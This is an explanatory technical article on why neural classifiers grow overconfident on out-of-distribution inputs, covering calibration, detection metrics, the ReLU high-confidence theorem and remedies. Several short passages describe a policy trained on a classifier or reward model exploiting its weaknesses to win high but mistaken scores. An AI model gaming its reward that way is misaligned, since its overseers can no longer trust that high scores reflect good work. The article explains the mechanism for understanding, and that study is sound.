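# Overconfidence of classifiers on out-of-distribution inputs and its effect when their outputs are used as feedback

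## What a classifier's probability means and when an input is out-of-distribution

A classifier is a model that learns from labeled examples to assign an input to one of a fixed set of classes. Most modern classifiers are neural networks that return a probability for each class. People usually read the largest probability, called the classifier's confidence, as the chance that its answer is right. This reading can be quite accurate for inputs that resemble the training data. But for an out-of-distribution (OOD) input, meaning one from a different source than the training data, the confidence can be near 100% even when none of the classes is correct. Researchers call this overconfidence. The problem grows when a second system learns from the classifier's output, because that system changes its behavior to get high scores, including mistaken ones.

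### From logits to probabilities

Take a classifier for photographs of cats and dogs. Its training set consists of inputs (the photographs) and labels (the word "cat" or "dog" that a person attached to each). For every photograph the network computes one raw score per class. These scores are the logits, and they can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the total:

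p(cat) = e^z(cat) / (e^z(cat) + e^z(dog))

If the logits are 2 for cat and 0 for dog, their exponentials are 7.39 and 1, so the classifier returns 0.88 for cat and 0.12 for dog.

Training adjusts the network's weights to lower the cross-entropy loss, which for one photograph is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives the correct label. In the example, the loss is 0.13 if the animal is a cat and 2.13 if it is a dog. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, pointed out that a network that already classifies almost all of its training examples correctly can lower the loss further by raising the probabilities of the labels it predicts. They also found that larger networks were more overconfident, but they did not make a causal claim.

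If the classifier is given a picture of an airplane, softmax still turns the network's two logits into two positive numbers that sum to one, so a low probability for cat forces a high one for dog. No output means "neither". The closest is 50/50, but that is also the correct output for a blurry photograph that could equally well show either animal, and nothing in training pushes airplanes toward it. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) observe in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that a cat-dog classifier may confidently mislabel an airplane if the picture contains features that happen to separate cats from dogs. For instance, if pointed shapes at the top of the image count toward "cat", a tail fin might lead the classifier to label the airplane a cat. The training task gave the network no reason to learn what distinguishes both animals from aircraft.

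Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so even if the airplane produced two low logits, the probabilities would not reflect that. Logits of −8 and −10 give the same top probability, 0.88, as logits of 2 and 0. The cross-entropy loss depends on the logits only through these probabilities, so it does not directly constrain the logits' overall level.

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed images of random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, and its average confidence was 91%. They attribute this to the fast-growing exponential in softmax, which turns modest differences between logits into large differences between probabilities, so the classifier rarely spreads probability evenly over the classes.

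### What "90% sure" takes for granted

The everyday reading of "90% cat" depends on what *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) calls the closed-set assumption, that test inputs come from the same distribution as the training data. Under that assumption, "90% cat" means that about 90% of the photographs from the training source that look like this one show cats. No photographs from that source look like the airplane, so its 90% can't be read this way.

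Probability notation makes the gap easy to see. The chance of meeting an input x together with a label y factors into two parts:

p(x, y) = p(y | x) · p(x)

The first factor, p(y | x), is the chance of each label given the input, and the second, p(x), is the chance of meeting that input at all. A classifier estimates only the first. Guo and colleagues cite the standard result that expected cross-entropy is minimized exactly when the model's probabilities equal the true p(y | x). But that expectation is taken over the training distribution, so wherever p(x) is zero, the network's output can take any value without affecting the loss. Two networks that agree on every pet photograph could have identical training losses even if they disagree on every airplane.

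Label uncertainty (doubt about which known class an input belongs to) and novelty (coming from outside the training distribution) can therefore vary separately. A picture of a cat behind frosted glass has high label uncertainty but isn't novel if the training set included such pictures. The airplane can have low label uncertainty even though it is novel.

### Calibration, and why it stays with its distribution

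A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so of 100 predictions made at confidence 0.8, about 80 should be right. Researchers measure departures from this with the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort predictions into bins by confidence, then average the gap between mean confidence and accuracy across the bins, weighting each bin by its size. Guo and colleagues measured an ECE of 16.5% for a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in 100 classes.

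They brought it down to 1.3% with temperature scaling, which divides every logit by one positive number T before applying softmax. With T = 2, logits of 2 and 0 become 1 and 0, and the confidence falls from 0.88 to 0.73. The practitioner picks T by minimizing cross-entropy on labeled examples held out from training, while the network's weights stay fixed. Dividing by a positive number doesn't change the order of the logits, so every predicted class stays the same. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, proved that among linear adjustments of the logits only temperature scaling has this property. They also note that if the classifier makes no mistakes on the held-out set, the best-fitting temperature is zero and every confidence goes to 100%. On a small set, a perfect score is probably luck, and this temperature would make the classifier overconfident.

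The same temperature T applies to every input, including airplanes. If the classifier gives an airplane logits of 10 and 0, a temperature of 2 lowers the classifier's confidence from 99.995% to 99.3%.

Calibration describes a classifier together with a distribution of inputs. Guo and colleagues explicitly assume that training, validation and test data all come from the same distribution. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, give an example of what can happen without that assumption. Suppose a model scores answers for correctness, giving half of them 1/4 and the other half 3/4. On the original distribution, answers scored 1/4 are right a quarter of the time and those scored 3/4 are right three quarters of the time, so calibration is perfect. On new distribution A, these rates stay the same and the calibration error is 0. On new distribution B, answers scored 3/4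 are right only a quarter of the time and those scored 1/4 are right three quarters of the time, so every score is off by 1/2. Yet A and B have the same mix of scores and the same overall accuracy of 50%, so a user can't tell from these which distribution the inputs come from.

Unlabeled data from the new distribution can't settle the question either. In a second proof, Afrin and Shihab consider an input whose prediction is correct with probability 1/4 in one possible world and 3/4 in another. Everything observable without new labels is identical in both worlds, so any procedure that lacks those labels must return the same estimate in both, and that estimate is off by at least 1/4 in one of them.

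These are worst cases. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) tested what happens in practice by applying 16 kinds of image distortion at five strengths to two standard datasets. Temperature scaling kept the calibration error low under mild distortion. The error rose significantly as the distortion got stronger, but stayed lower than with no correction. Averaging the predictions of several separately trained networks worked better than temperature scaling under strong distortion.

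Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, compared three recent image models with three older ones and found the recent ones underconfident on familiar images, so the old generalization that neural networks are overconfident no longer holds for such images. Distortion raised confidence relative to accuracy in all six models. In the recent ones, this partly offset the initial underconfidence, so their calibration improved under shift. Temperature scaling corrects the underconfidence on familiar images, which leaves less of it to offset the rise under distortion. For one recent model, ConvNeXt, it cut the ECE on familiar images from 0.094 to 0.016. For another, EVA, it left the ECE under the strongest distortions 0.034 higher than with no correction.

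Users can make calibration somewhat more robust to distribution shift. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 models on eight tasks, several of them medical, with realistic changes such as a different scanner or hospital population. For single models, the most effective measure was to add a few unrelated images (photographs of textures) to the data used to fit the correction. However, gains under shift often came with worse calibration on familiar data. For language models that grade answers, Afrin and Shihab found that temperature scaling fitted on one task made the scores worse in 13% of transfers to another task. Platt scaling, which fits two numbers, did so in 34%. When temperature scaling used 16 labels from the new task, it made the scores worse in 9% of transfers. These rates are rough because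 each task had only 40 items, but they support the same practical conclusion as the proof, that labels from the new distribution are very useful.

### Three ways for an input to be unfamiliar

In all of these experiments, the correct class was still on the classifier's list. This is covariate shift, in which the conditions change but the classes stay the same, as when a dog is blurred, drawn as a cartoon or photographed at night. Ideally, the classifier should still identify the correct class. Semantic shift introduces new classes. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats the two as independent axes and uses a driving system as an example. A bicycle is semantic shift if the system has no category for it, while familiar categories seen at night are covariate shift. An input can have both, such as a photo of a fox at night given to the cat-dog classifier.

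Under semantic shift, an input belongs to none of the classes a classifier can choose from, so every answer it can give is wrong. Because its accuracy on these inputs is zero, any confidence is too high, and the only calibrated response is to refuse to answer.

Researchers further divide new classes by their closeness to the known ones. A fox is near-OOD for the cat-dog classifier, and a page of handwriting is far-OOD. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a widely used benchmark, define these terms by assigning datasets to each group. For a classifier of ten kinds of objects and animals, the near group contains pictures of other specific things, such as apples and bottles, and the far group contains digits, textures and scenery. For ImageNet, which has 1,000 diverse classes, they found no clear way to separate near from far by the meanings of the labels, so they sorted datasets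 by how difficult they were for existing detectors. Detectors are therefore expected to do worse on the ImageNet near group.

Papers define "out-of-distribution" (OOD) differently, so it helps to check which definition a paper uses. Zhang and colleagues reserve "OOD" for new classes and count a blurred dog as in-distribution. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) classifies adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately altered to fool a model, as covariate shift, along with harmless changes of style. This definition is defensible, but it groups deliberately sought inputs with those that occur by chance.

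### AUROC and FPR95

An OOD detector gives each input a score for how normal it looks and rejects inputs below some threshold. The simplest detector uses the classifier's own confidence as the score. Suppose someone tests it on 20 pet photographs and five airplanes, with these results:

| Images | Confidence |
| --- | --- |
| 1 pet | 0.55 |
| 1 pet | 0.70 |
| 18 pets | between 0.90 and 0.99 |
| 5 airplanes | 0.51, 0.60, 0.75, 0.85, 0.999 |

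AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a random in-distribution input looks more normal than a random OOD one. The 20 pets and 5 airplanes form 100 pairs. The airplane at 0.51 scores below all 20 pets, the one at 0.60 below 19, those at 0.75 and 0.85 below 18 each, and the one at 0.999 below none. So 75 of the 100 pairs are ordered correctly, and the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. A value under 0.5 means that OOD images tend to get higher confidence than in-distribution ones. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (2018) describes this reversal.

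FPR95, the false positive rate at 95% acceptance, is the share of OOD inputs that a detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of in-distribution inputs. In the example, a threshold of 0.70 accepts 19 of the 20 pets. Three of the five airplanes also pass, so the FPR95 is 60%. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) defines the measure this way. Zhang and colleagues instead count OOD inputs as the positives, so their FPR95 is the share of in-distribution inputs that the detector rejects when it catches 95% of the OOD ones. In the example, the detector must catch all five airplanes to reach 95%, and because one of them scores 0.999, it must also reject every pet, which makes the FPR95 100%. AUROC is the same under both conventions.

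AUROC and FPR95 can also give quite different impressions of real detectors. Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested a method that compares a network's internal activity on an input with the average for the predicted class. On an ImageNet classifier, it reached an AUROC of 98.6% against handwritten digits, with an FPR95 of 3.5%. Against SSB-Hard, a near-OOD set, it had a seemingly passable AUROC of 72.6%, but its FPR95 was 83.8%, meaning it failed to flag more than four in five of the unfamiliar images.

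Both measures also depend only on how inputs rank. The digit classifier that averaged 91% confidence on noise still had an AUROC of 90% for detecting that noise, because real digits mostly received even higher confidence. A detector with a well-placed threshold can use the ranking, but the ranking doesn't help a system that treats the confidence as the probability of being correct.

### When the output becomes feedback

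A feedback signal is a number or label that a learning system uses to change its behavior. A system that uses a classifier's output as feedback treats that output as correct. The system being trained is called the policy, a rule that assigns each situation a probability distribution over possible actions. In reinforcement learning, the policy receives a numerical reward for its actions, and training makes actions with higher reward more likely.

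A classifier might reward a robot based on camera images. For example, an engineer photographs a drawer when it is closed and when it is not, trains a two-class model on the pictures, and uses the model's probability of "closed" as the robot's reward, so that no person has to watch each attempt. Because the model has only two classes, it also assigns a probability of "closed" to views the engineer never photographed, such as the robot's own arm covering the lens.

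A classifier can also label data for further training. Its predicted classes for unlabeled photographs are treated as the correct labels when it or another model is next trained. If it classifies a photograph of an airplane as "cat" with 99% probability, the photograph enters the new training set labeled as a cat.

Language models mostly learn from a reward model that people's comparisons have shaped. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the standard recipe. An annotator sees two answers to one prompt and picks the better one. In their running example the question is who the South African president is, one answer names Jacob Zuma, and the annotator prefers a longer one that names Cyril Ramaphosa and advises checking recent sources. The reward model gives each answer a single number r, and the difference between the two numbers sets the predicted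 chance of each choice:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

This works like the cat-dog classifier, except that the classes are "A is better" and "B is better", and the logit is the difference between two scores. Rewards of 2 and 0 give a probability of 0.88, just as logits of 2 and 0 did, and training minimizes the same cross-entropy loss. Liu and colleagues note that if r is a weighted sum of features of the answer, the procedure amounts to logistic regression on the differences between the two answers' features.

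The comparisons also lack a "neither" option. When both answers are bad, the annotator's choice records only which is less bad. The formula uses only differences between rewards, so adding 100 to every reward changes no prediction, and the comparisons cannot fix a zero point. A reward of 2 therefore has no meaning by itself as a grade.

Reinforcement learning nevertheless uses r(A) by itself. The policy writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and training raises the expected score, usually minus a penalty on the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's distribution over answers has moved from where it started. Liu and colleagues explain that without this penalty the policy may drift and exploit weaknesses of the reward model. The drift is also a distribution shift caused by training. Each update changes which answers the policy writes, so the reward model increasingly scores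 answers from a different source than its training pairs came from.

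## Why confidence can rise with distance from the training data

Cross-entropy training doesn't constrain a classifier's output where there are no training examples, but for a large family of neural networks, confidence far from the data tends to be high rather than arbitrary. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that multiplying almost any input by a large enough number brings such a network's confidence as close to 100% as one likes.

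The theorem applies to networks that use rectified linear units, or ReLUs. Each unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise, so ReLU(t) = max(0, t). The theorem also covers leaky ReLUs, which shrink negative values instead of replacing them with zero, and networks with convolutional layers, residual connections and pooling. Most image classifiers fit this description when the proof appeared in 2018.

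### The theorem and its proof

Write f_k(x) for the logit of class k, and αx for the input x with every number in it multiplied by α. For almost every x and any ε > 0, there is a factor α and a class k such that

e^f_k(αx) / Σ_r e^f_r(αx) ≥ 1 − ε

and the largest class probability tends to 1 as α grows without limit.

The proof begins by dividing the input space into regions according to which units are on (positive) and which are off. Within a region, each ReLU either copies its input or outputs zero, so every layer multiplies by a matrix and adds a constant. The whole network therefore does the same, and its logits are an affine function f(x) = Vx + a, where the matrix V has one row per class. Each on/off pattern has its own V and a, but a network with N units has at most 2^N patterns, so there are finitely many regions. Each region is convex, meaning that the straight line between any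 two of its points stays inside it, because it is an intersection of half-spaces, one for each unit.

The ray from the origin through x may cross many regions, but it can't leave one and return later, because each region is convex and so contains the whole segment between any two of its points. There are only finitely many regions, so the ray eventually enters one and stays there. The training set is also finite, so the ray eventually goes beyond all the training points.

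In that last region, the logit of class k at αx is α(v_k · x) + a_k, where v_k is the row of V for class k. Each logit is thus a straight line in α. The class with the steepest line, k*, eventually overtakes all the others, and its lead over any other class l is

α(v_k* − v_l) · x + (a_k* − a_l)

which grows linearly. The softmax probability of k* equals 1 / (1 + the sum of e^(−lead) over the other classes). As the leads grow, every term in that sum goes to 0 and the probability goes to 1.

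The theorem requires that V has no two identical rows in any region. If the two classes with the fastest-rising logits had identical rows, their logits would rise at the same rate and the gap between them would not grow. Even with different rows, two classes can tie for a few exactly balanced choices of x, which is why the theorem holds for "almost every" input. Hein and colleagues consider identical rows hardly imaginable in a normally trained network unless its output is constant. In *Analysis of Confident-Classifiers for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues (2019) agree that ties in every outer region are very unlikely, because nothing in training enforces them.

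A network with one input x and one hidden unit, h = max(0, x), shows both the usual case, in which confidence rises with distance from the training data, and an exception, in which it stays constant. Suppose the logits are 0.8h + 0.2 for class A and −0.3h + 0.5 for class B, and all the training inputs lie between 0 and 2. For positive x, h equals x, so A's logit exceeds B's by 1.1x − 0.3. The confidence is about 0.69 at x = 1, 0.995 at x = 5 and 0.99998 at x = 10, although the training data provide no more evidence about x = 10 than about x = 5. For negative x, h is 0 and both logits are constant, so the confidence stays at about 0.57 in favor of B, however negative x becomes.

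Temperature scaling can't prevent the rise in confidence, because the top logit's lead over the others still grows linearly after division by T. With T = 2, the example network reaches a confidence of 0.99998 at x = 19.7 instead of x = 10. Rejecting low-confidence predictions doesn't help either, because the classifier's confidence on these inputs is high.

The proof also applies to any weights that meet the condition, whatever data or training method produced them. Better training can move the high-confidence regions farther out, but removing them requires changing the architecture.

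### Scaled noise and the range of real inputs

Hein and colleagues measured how far out the effect begins, using images of uniform random noise. For each image, they searched for the smallest scaling factor α, starting from 1, at which the classifier reached 99.9% confidence. Over 10,000 trials, the median factor was 1.5 for a classifier trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. It was 8.1 for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, 9.9 for CIFAR-100, and 28.1 for SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. Training the CIFAR-10 network to give low confidence on noise raised its median factor to 45.3, but the network still reached 99.9% confidence.

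The theorem needs an unbounded input space, so, as the paper acknowledges, it doesn't directly apply to images, whose pixel values run from 0 to 1. Most of the scaled inputs exceed that range, so no camera could produce them. The paper therefore reports a test in which the scaled noise was projected back into the allowed range, which turns every value above 1 into a 1. The classifiers still gave more than 95% confidence to 98.7% of these images on MNIST and to 99.9% on CIFAR-10.

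At a factor of 8.1, about 88% of the values in a noise image exceed 1, so after projection the image is mostly white with scattered specks, which is an odd but valid input. The experiment shows that these particular networks were already very confident on some strange inputs within the pixel range. This doesn't follow from the theorem, which would allow a network to be unsure everywhere in that range.

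Vernekar and colleagues also found high confidence at moderate distances. They drew two classes of points from clusters centered at (−10, 0) and (10, 0), each with a standard deviation of 1, and added unfamiliar points just outside the clusters. They trained a ReLU network to classify the clusters and to give both classes equal probability on the unfamiliar points. When they tested it on a square running from −50 to 50 in both directions, the low confidence around the edge of the data had not spread outward, and the network was highly confident on many points far from either cluster. Networks with sigmoid units, whose outputs are bounded, showed a similar pattern with fewer high-confidence points.

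The objection about bounded inputs is weaker for some kinds of data. In a hospital record, for example, a clerk might enter a patient's weight in grams instead of kilograms. Ulmer and Cinà (2020) proved in *Know Your Limits* that, under mild conditions, a ReLU classifier's probabilities settle at fixed values as a single number in the input becomes extreme, so its uncertainty stops responding to how extreme that number is. They extended the result to several other measures of uncertainty, including ones based on ensembles of networks.

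### Changing what happens far away

In the proof, confidence rises because the gap between the largest logit and the others grows in proportion to distance. Researchers have developed several methods to change this behavior, and the methods' guarantees differ considerably.

The oldest solution is to let all the logits fade. A radial basis function (RBF) network computes them from the distances between the input and the training examples x_l:

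f_k(x) = Σ_l c_kl · e^(−γ‖x − x_l‖²)

Every training example contributes a bump, with a height c_kl for class k and a width set by γ. Far from all the examples, every logit is close to zero, and equal logits give equal probabilities. With K classes, the confidence therefore approaches 1/K. Hein and colleagues proved that every class probability is within ε of 1/K once the squared distance to the nearest training example is at least

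(1/γ) · log(A / log(1 + Kε))

where A measures how much the bump heights of two classes can differ in total. With two classes, γ = 1, A = 100 and ε = 0.01, a distance of 2.9 is enough. Raising A to 10,000 increases it only to 3.6. The guarantee thus comes with an explicit and often short distance, and Hein and colleagues called finding something similar for a class of neural networks a very important open problem.

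Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, solved it by combining a ReLU classifier with two models of how common an input is. One estimates its density in the training data, p_in(x), and the other its density in a broad collection of unrelated images, p_out(x). If the classifier's softmax probability for class y is s_y(x), the combined model returns

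p(y | x) = (s_y(x) · p_in(x) + (1/K) · p_out(x)) / (p_in(x) + p_out(x))

when familiar and unfamiliar inputs are equally likely in advance. Suppose a two-class network gives an input a confidence of 0.999. If p_in is a thousand times p_out, the combined model's confidence stays at 0.998 or so. If p_out is a thousand times p_in, it drops to 0.5005.

Both density models are mixtures of Gaussians, and the theorem requires every Gaussian in p_out to be wider than every one in p_in. The ratio of p_out to p_in then keeps growing far from the data, and the confidence tends to 1/K. As with RBF networks, the proof gives a distance at which this takes effect. It also gives an upper limit on the confidence throughout a ball around any chosen input. *Provably Robust Detection of Out-of-distribution Data (almost) for free* (2021) describes a later joint classifier whose confidence also provably falls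 with distance.

#### A Gaussian over the last layer

Another approach needs less computation. It keeps the trained network and treats its last-layer weights as uncertain. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) replaces the single set of weights with a Gaussian distribution and averages the predictions over it. In the one-dimensional example, if the slope of A's lead is uncertain, with a mean of 1.1 and a standard deviation of 1, about 86% of the possible slopes are positive. Far to the right, networks with those slopes give A a probability near 1, while the other 14% give B a probability near 1. The averaged confidence therefore levels off around 0.86.

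For two classes, Kristiadi and colleagues approximate the averaged confidence by sigmoid(|z|), with

z = μ · φ / √(1 + (π/8) · φᵀΣφ)

where φ is the vector of features entering the last layer, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the weights. As the input moves outward, the numerator grows linearly. The variance φᵀΣφ grows quadratically, but its square root also grows only linearly, so z approaches a constant. (In the example, this approximation gives a limit of 0.85.) They proved that the limit is at most

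sigmoid(‖μ‖ / √((π/8) · λ_min))

where λ_min is the variance of the weights in the direction in which they are least uncertain.

This guarantees a limit below 1, but the limit can be very close to it. If the slope's standard deviation is 0.1 instead of 1, the limit in the example is 0.99999998. In tests on noise images multiplied by 2,000, average confidence fell to 17.4% on CIFAR-10, not far from the ideal 10% for ten classes, but was still 99.9% on MNIST. The proof covers only two classes, so it doesn't apply to these ten-class results. In a two-class CIFAR-10 test with noise multiplied by 100, the Gaussian brought average confidence down to 50.6%, while temperature scaling left it at 97.6%.

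The method is easy to add to an existing classifier because it requires no retraining. Kristiadi and colleagues obtained the covariance from the curvature of the loss around the trained weights. In the two-class case, the approximation also does not change any predicted class.

#### Adding infinitely many features

Confidence falls all the way to equal probabilities only if the variance grows faster than quadratically. *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (2020), a follow-up by the same three researchers, achieves this by adding infinitely many ReLU units, spaced evenly along each input dimension and pointing away from the data. An input farther out switches on more of these units, and each one adds some uncertainty. Together they add variance that grows with the cube of the distance. The lead still grows linearly, so z shrinks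 like 1/√α and the probabilities become equal.

The combined effect of the infinitely many units has a simple formula, so there is no need to compute them individually. They add nothing to the average logits and almost no variance near the origin, where centering and scaling can place the data. The resulting theorem holds for any number of classes K, with a limit of exactly 1/K. It relies on approximating the network as linear in its weights and on averaging the softmax with an approximate formula like the one for z above.

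#### An extra class for unfamiliar inputs

A classifier can also have an additional class for "none of these", which Vernekar and colleagues recommended for their two-cluster problem. After they trained the classifier on unfamiliar points around the clusters, it correctly assigned distant points to the extra class too. They noted that they couldn't guarantee this in general. By the ReLU theorem, some class dominates far from the data in almost every direction, but it isn't guaranteed to be the extra one.

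*Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (Rashid, Hacker and colleagues, 2024) describes a classifier with an extra class, whose logit is computed from squared features with only positive weights. If the features grow, this logit grows quadratically while the ordinary ones grow linearly. Rashid and colleagues proved that no ordinary class can then approach a probability of 1, whatever network computes the features. For ReLU networks, they also proved that the extra class's probability tends to 1 as an input moves farther out in almost every direction.

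One test of this used noise images multiplied by 10,000. It measured FPR95, the share of these images accepted as in-distribution when the threshold accepts 95% of real in-distribution images. On CIFAR-10, FPR95 was 100% for a standard classifier and 0% for the version with squared features. With an ordinary extra class, it averaged 20% over five runs, and 40% when the images moved away in random directions. The error bars suggest that the ordinary extra class failed completely in one of five runs in the first case and two of five in the second, and worked perfectly in the rest.

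#### Between the data and infinity

Most of these theorems describe a limit, so the table gives the probability of class A at finite distances in the one-dimensional example, with settings chosen for illustration.

| Version of the classifier | x = 1 | x = 10 | x = 100 | x = 10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 0.69 | 0.99998 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Temperature of 2 | 0.60 | 0.995 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
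| Gaussian slope, standard deviation 1 | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Gaussian slope, standard deviation 0.1 | 0.69 | 0.9999 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Same Gaussian plus a variance of 0.01x³ | 0.69 | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.54 |
| Extra class with logit 0.05x² − 3 | 0.68 | 0.998 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

At x = 10, five times as far out as the farthest training example, every version except the one with the wide Gaussian still gives A a probability of at least 0.99. Other settings would bring the confidence down sooner, but the limits alone don't determine where that happens. RBF networks and Meinke and Hein's construction have an advantage here because their guarantees include a distance.

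Results on real images are consistent with this. Kristiadi and colleagues tested a version of the infinite-feature method that also adds variance in the hidden layers, measuring each classifier's average FPR95 across five unfamiliar datasets. The method lowered the average from 24.8% to 3.9% for the MNIST classifier, but only from 29.8% to 29.6% for the CIFAR-10 classifier. When they also used noise images to tune the method, the CIFAR-10 average fell to 24.2%.

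Rashid and colleagues found that squaring the features made little difference on realistic CIFAR-10 tests. The average FPR95 was 6.0% for an extra class with squared features, 5.7% for an ordinary extra class, and 51.1% for a standard classifier. Both extra classes were trained on 300,000 unrelated images, which probably accounts for most of the improvement. A guarantee about inputs infinitely far from the training data is largely separate from good performance on unfamiliar images near it.

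### Layer normalization and current architectures

Many newer networks use layer normalization, which limits the growth of logits. For each input, it takes the outputs of one layer, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation. If multiplying the input by 1,000 makes those outputs about 1,000 times larger, the division cancels the factor, and later layers receive almost the same numbers as before.

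Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, proved that for some training sets, the average output of an infinitely wide, fully connected network without layer normalization grows without limit as inputs get larger. After training, an infinitely wide network's average output is a weighted sum of similarities between the new input and the training inputs. The similarity measure, called the neural tangent kernel, depends only on the architecture, and without layer normalization it grows with the size of the input. They also proved that a single layer normalization anywhere in the network keeps the kernel bounded, so the average output stays below a fixed bound for every input, whatever the training set.

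The theorem covers only networks trained to predict numbers with a squared-error loss, and it averages over random starting weights. The bound grows in proportion to the number of training examples and may be loose. It also depends on the training process, because Ziomek and colleagues show that some networks with layer normalization fit the training data as well as possible and still have arbitrarily large outputs elsewhere.

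Their experiments with ordinary, finite networks agree with the theory. On one-dimensional data, networks without layer normalization extended the trend at the edge of the data in a straight line, while those with it soon leveled off. In a more realistic test, they trained networks on proteins with a small surface area and had them predict a structural measurement of proteins with a larger one. Predictions from the networks with layer normalization explained about 50% of the variance, compared with 31% without it.

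Rashid and colleagues give a simpler argument for a classifier with fixed weights. Everything after a layer normalization stays bounded, including the logits, so confidence can't come arbitrarily close to 100%. This requires that no connection bypasses the normalization on the way to the logits. Batch normalization, a related method common in image networks, doesn't provide the same bound. After training, it shifts and scales every input's activations by the same stored numbers, so an extreme input remains extreme.

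Layer normalization just before the logits are computed bounds them, but they can still be large enough to give very high confidence. Without learned rescaling, normalizing a layer of n units gives a vector of length √n. One class's logit can then exceed another's by as much as √n times the length of the difference between their weight vectors, plus a constant. With 512 units and a weight difference of length 1, the product is 22.6. A two-class classifier needs a logit difference of only 6.9 for 99.9% confidence.

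Classifiers also reach leads of this size on familiar images. In *ADS-C* (2026), a study of protecting classifiers from copying, the median top probability on CIFAR-10 was above 0.99999, which would require a lead of about 11.5 in a two-class model. A network's confidence can therefore easily level off near certainty, even when the predicted class is wrong. Ziomek and colleagues caution that bounded predictions need not be correct.

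Normalization layers are now standard. *The Hidden Power of Normalization Layers in Neural Networks* (2025) lists ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek among the systems that depend on them. These layers can also affect confidence on ordinary inputs. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) reports that removing layer normalization from GPT-2 language models made them markedly more overconfident, with calibration error rising to 0.034 in one comparison. This may be partly because certain neurons in the last layer, which adjust the model's confidence, work mainly through the normalization.

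Many current networks use smooth activation functions such as GELU and Swish instead of ReLU, but this change matters less here, since Ziomek and colleagues show that these functions behave almost exactly like ReLU for large inputs. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) argues that transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, inherit the problem of unbounded outer regions because each of their blocks contains an ordinary feed-forward network. This is true of the feed-forward network alone, but normalization before it keeps its inputs within a limited range, and normalization just before the output layer also limits the range of the logits.

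Language models also take sequences of tokens from a fixed vocabulary as input, so a user can't scale an input along a ray as the proof does. The ReLU theorem therefore can't explain why a reward model scores a bad answer too highly. Such an answer consists of familiar tokens in an unfamiliar combination, and the training comparisons may do little to determine its score.

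## Unfamiliar inputs met by chance and inputs found by search

Few unfamiliar inputs are scaled-up versions of familiar ones. An image classifier in use is more likely to receive a blurred photograph, a drawing, or an object outside its classes, and its confidence usually falls on such inputs. This pattern holds for inputs met by chance, which nothing selected for their score, but not for searched inputs, which an optimization process finds by looking for a high score. A network can have the lowest possible confidence on random noise images and still have almost full confidence on the same images after someone adjusts them to raise it.

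### The drift toward a constant prediction

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, trained networks on eight datasets of images and text and tested them on unusual versions of the same material, including blurred faces, photographs with added noise, sketches of familiar objects, and skin images from patients in another country. The more unusual the inputs, the closer the predictions came to a constant.

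That constant was roughly the best guess a network could make without seeing the input at all. Kang and colleagues call it the optimal constant solution:

f* = the constant f that minimizes (1/N) Σ_i L(f, y_i)

where L is the training loss and y_1 to y_N are the training labels. For a classifier trained with cross-entropy, f* is the set of class frequencies. If three quarters of the training photographs show cats, the best blind guess is 75% cat and 25% dog, and with ten equally common classes it is 10% for each. Some of the networks predicted a number together with a margin of error. Their margins grew on unusual inputs, so the effect isn't just that all of a network's outputs shrink toward zero.

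The researchers measured how unusual a test set was by training a simple second classifier to tell it apart from the training set. The trend held for convolutional networks and transformers and for three loss functions. All these tests involved covariate shift, so they don't directly show what happens with new classes.

The explanation lies in how each layer combines its inputs with constants. A layer computes

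σ(Wφ(x) + b)

where φ(x) is the vector of features from the layer before, W is a matrix of weights, b is a vector of bias terms that are the same for every input, and σ is a nonlinear function such as ReLU. In a trained network, the features of familiar inputs lie mostly along the few directions to which W responds strongly. Features of unusual inputs lie partly outside those directions, so Wφ(x) is smaller. The loss builds up from layer to layer until the biases largely determine the output. When Kang and colleagues calculated what a network would return if only its constants remained, the result closely matched the best blind guess.

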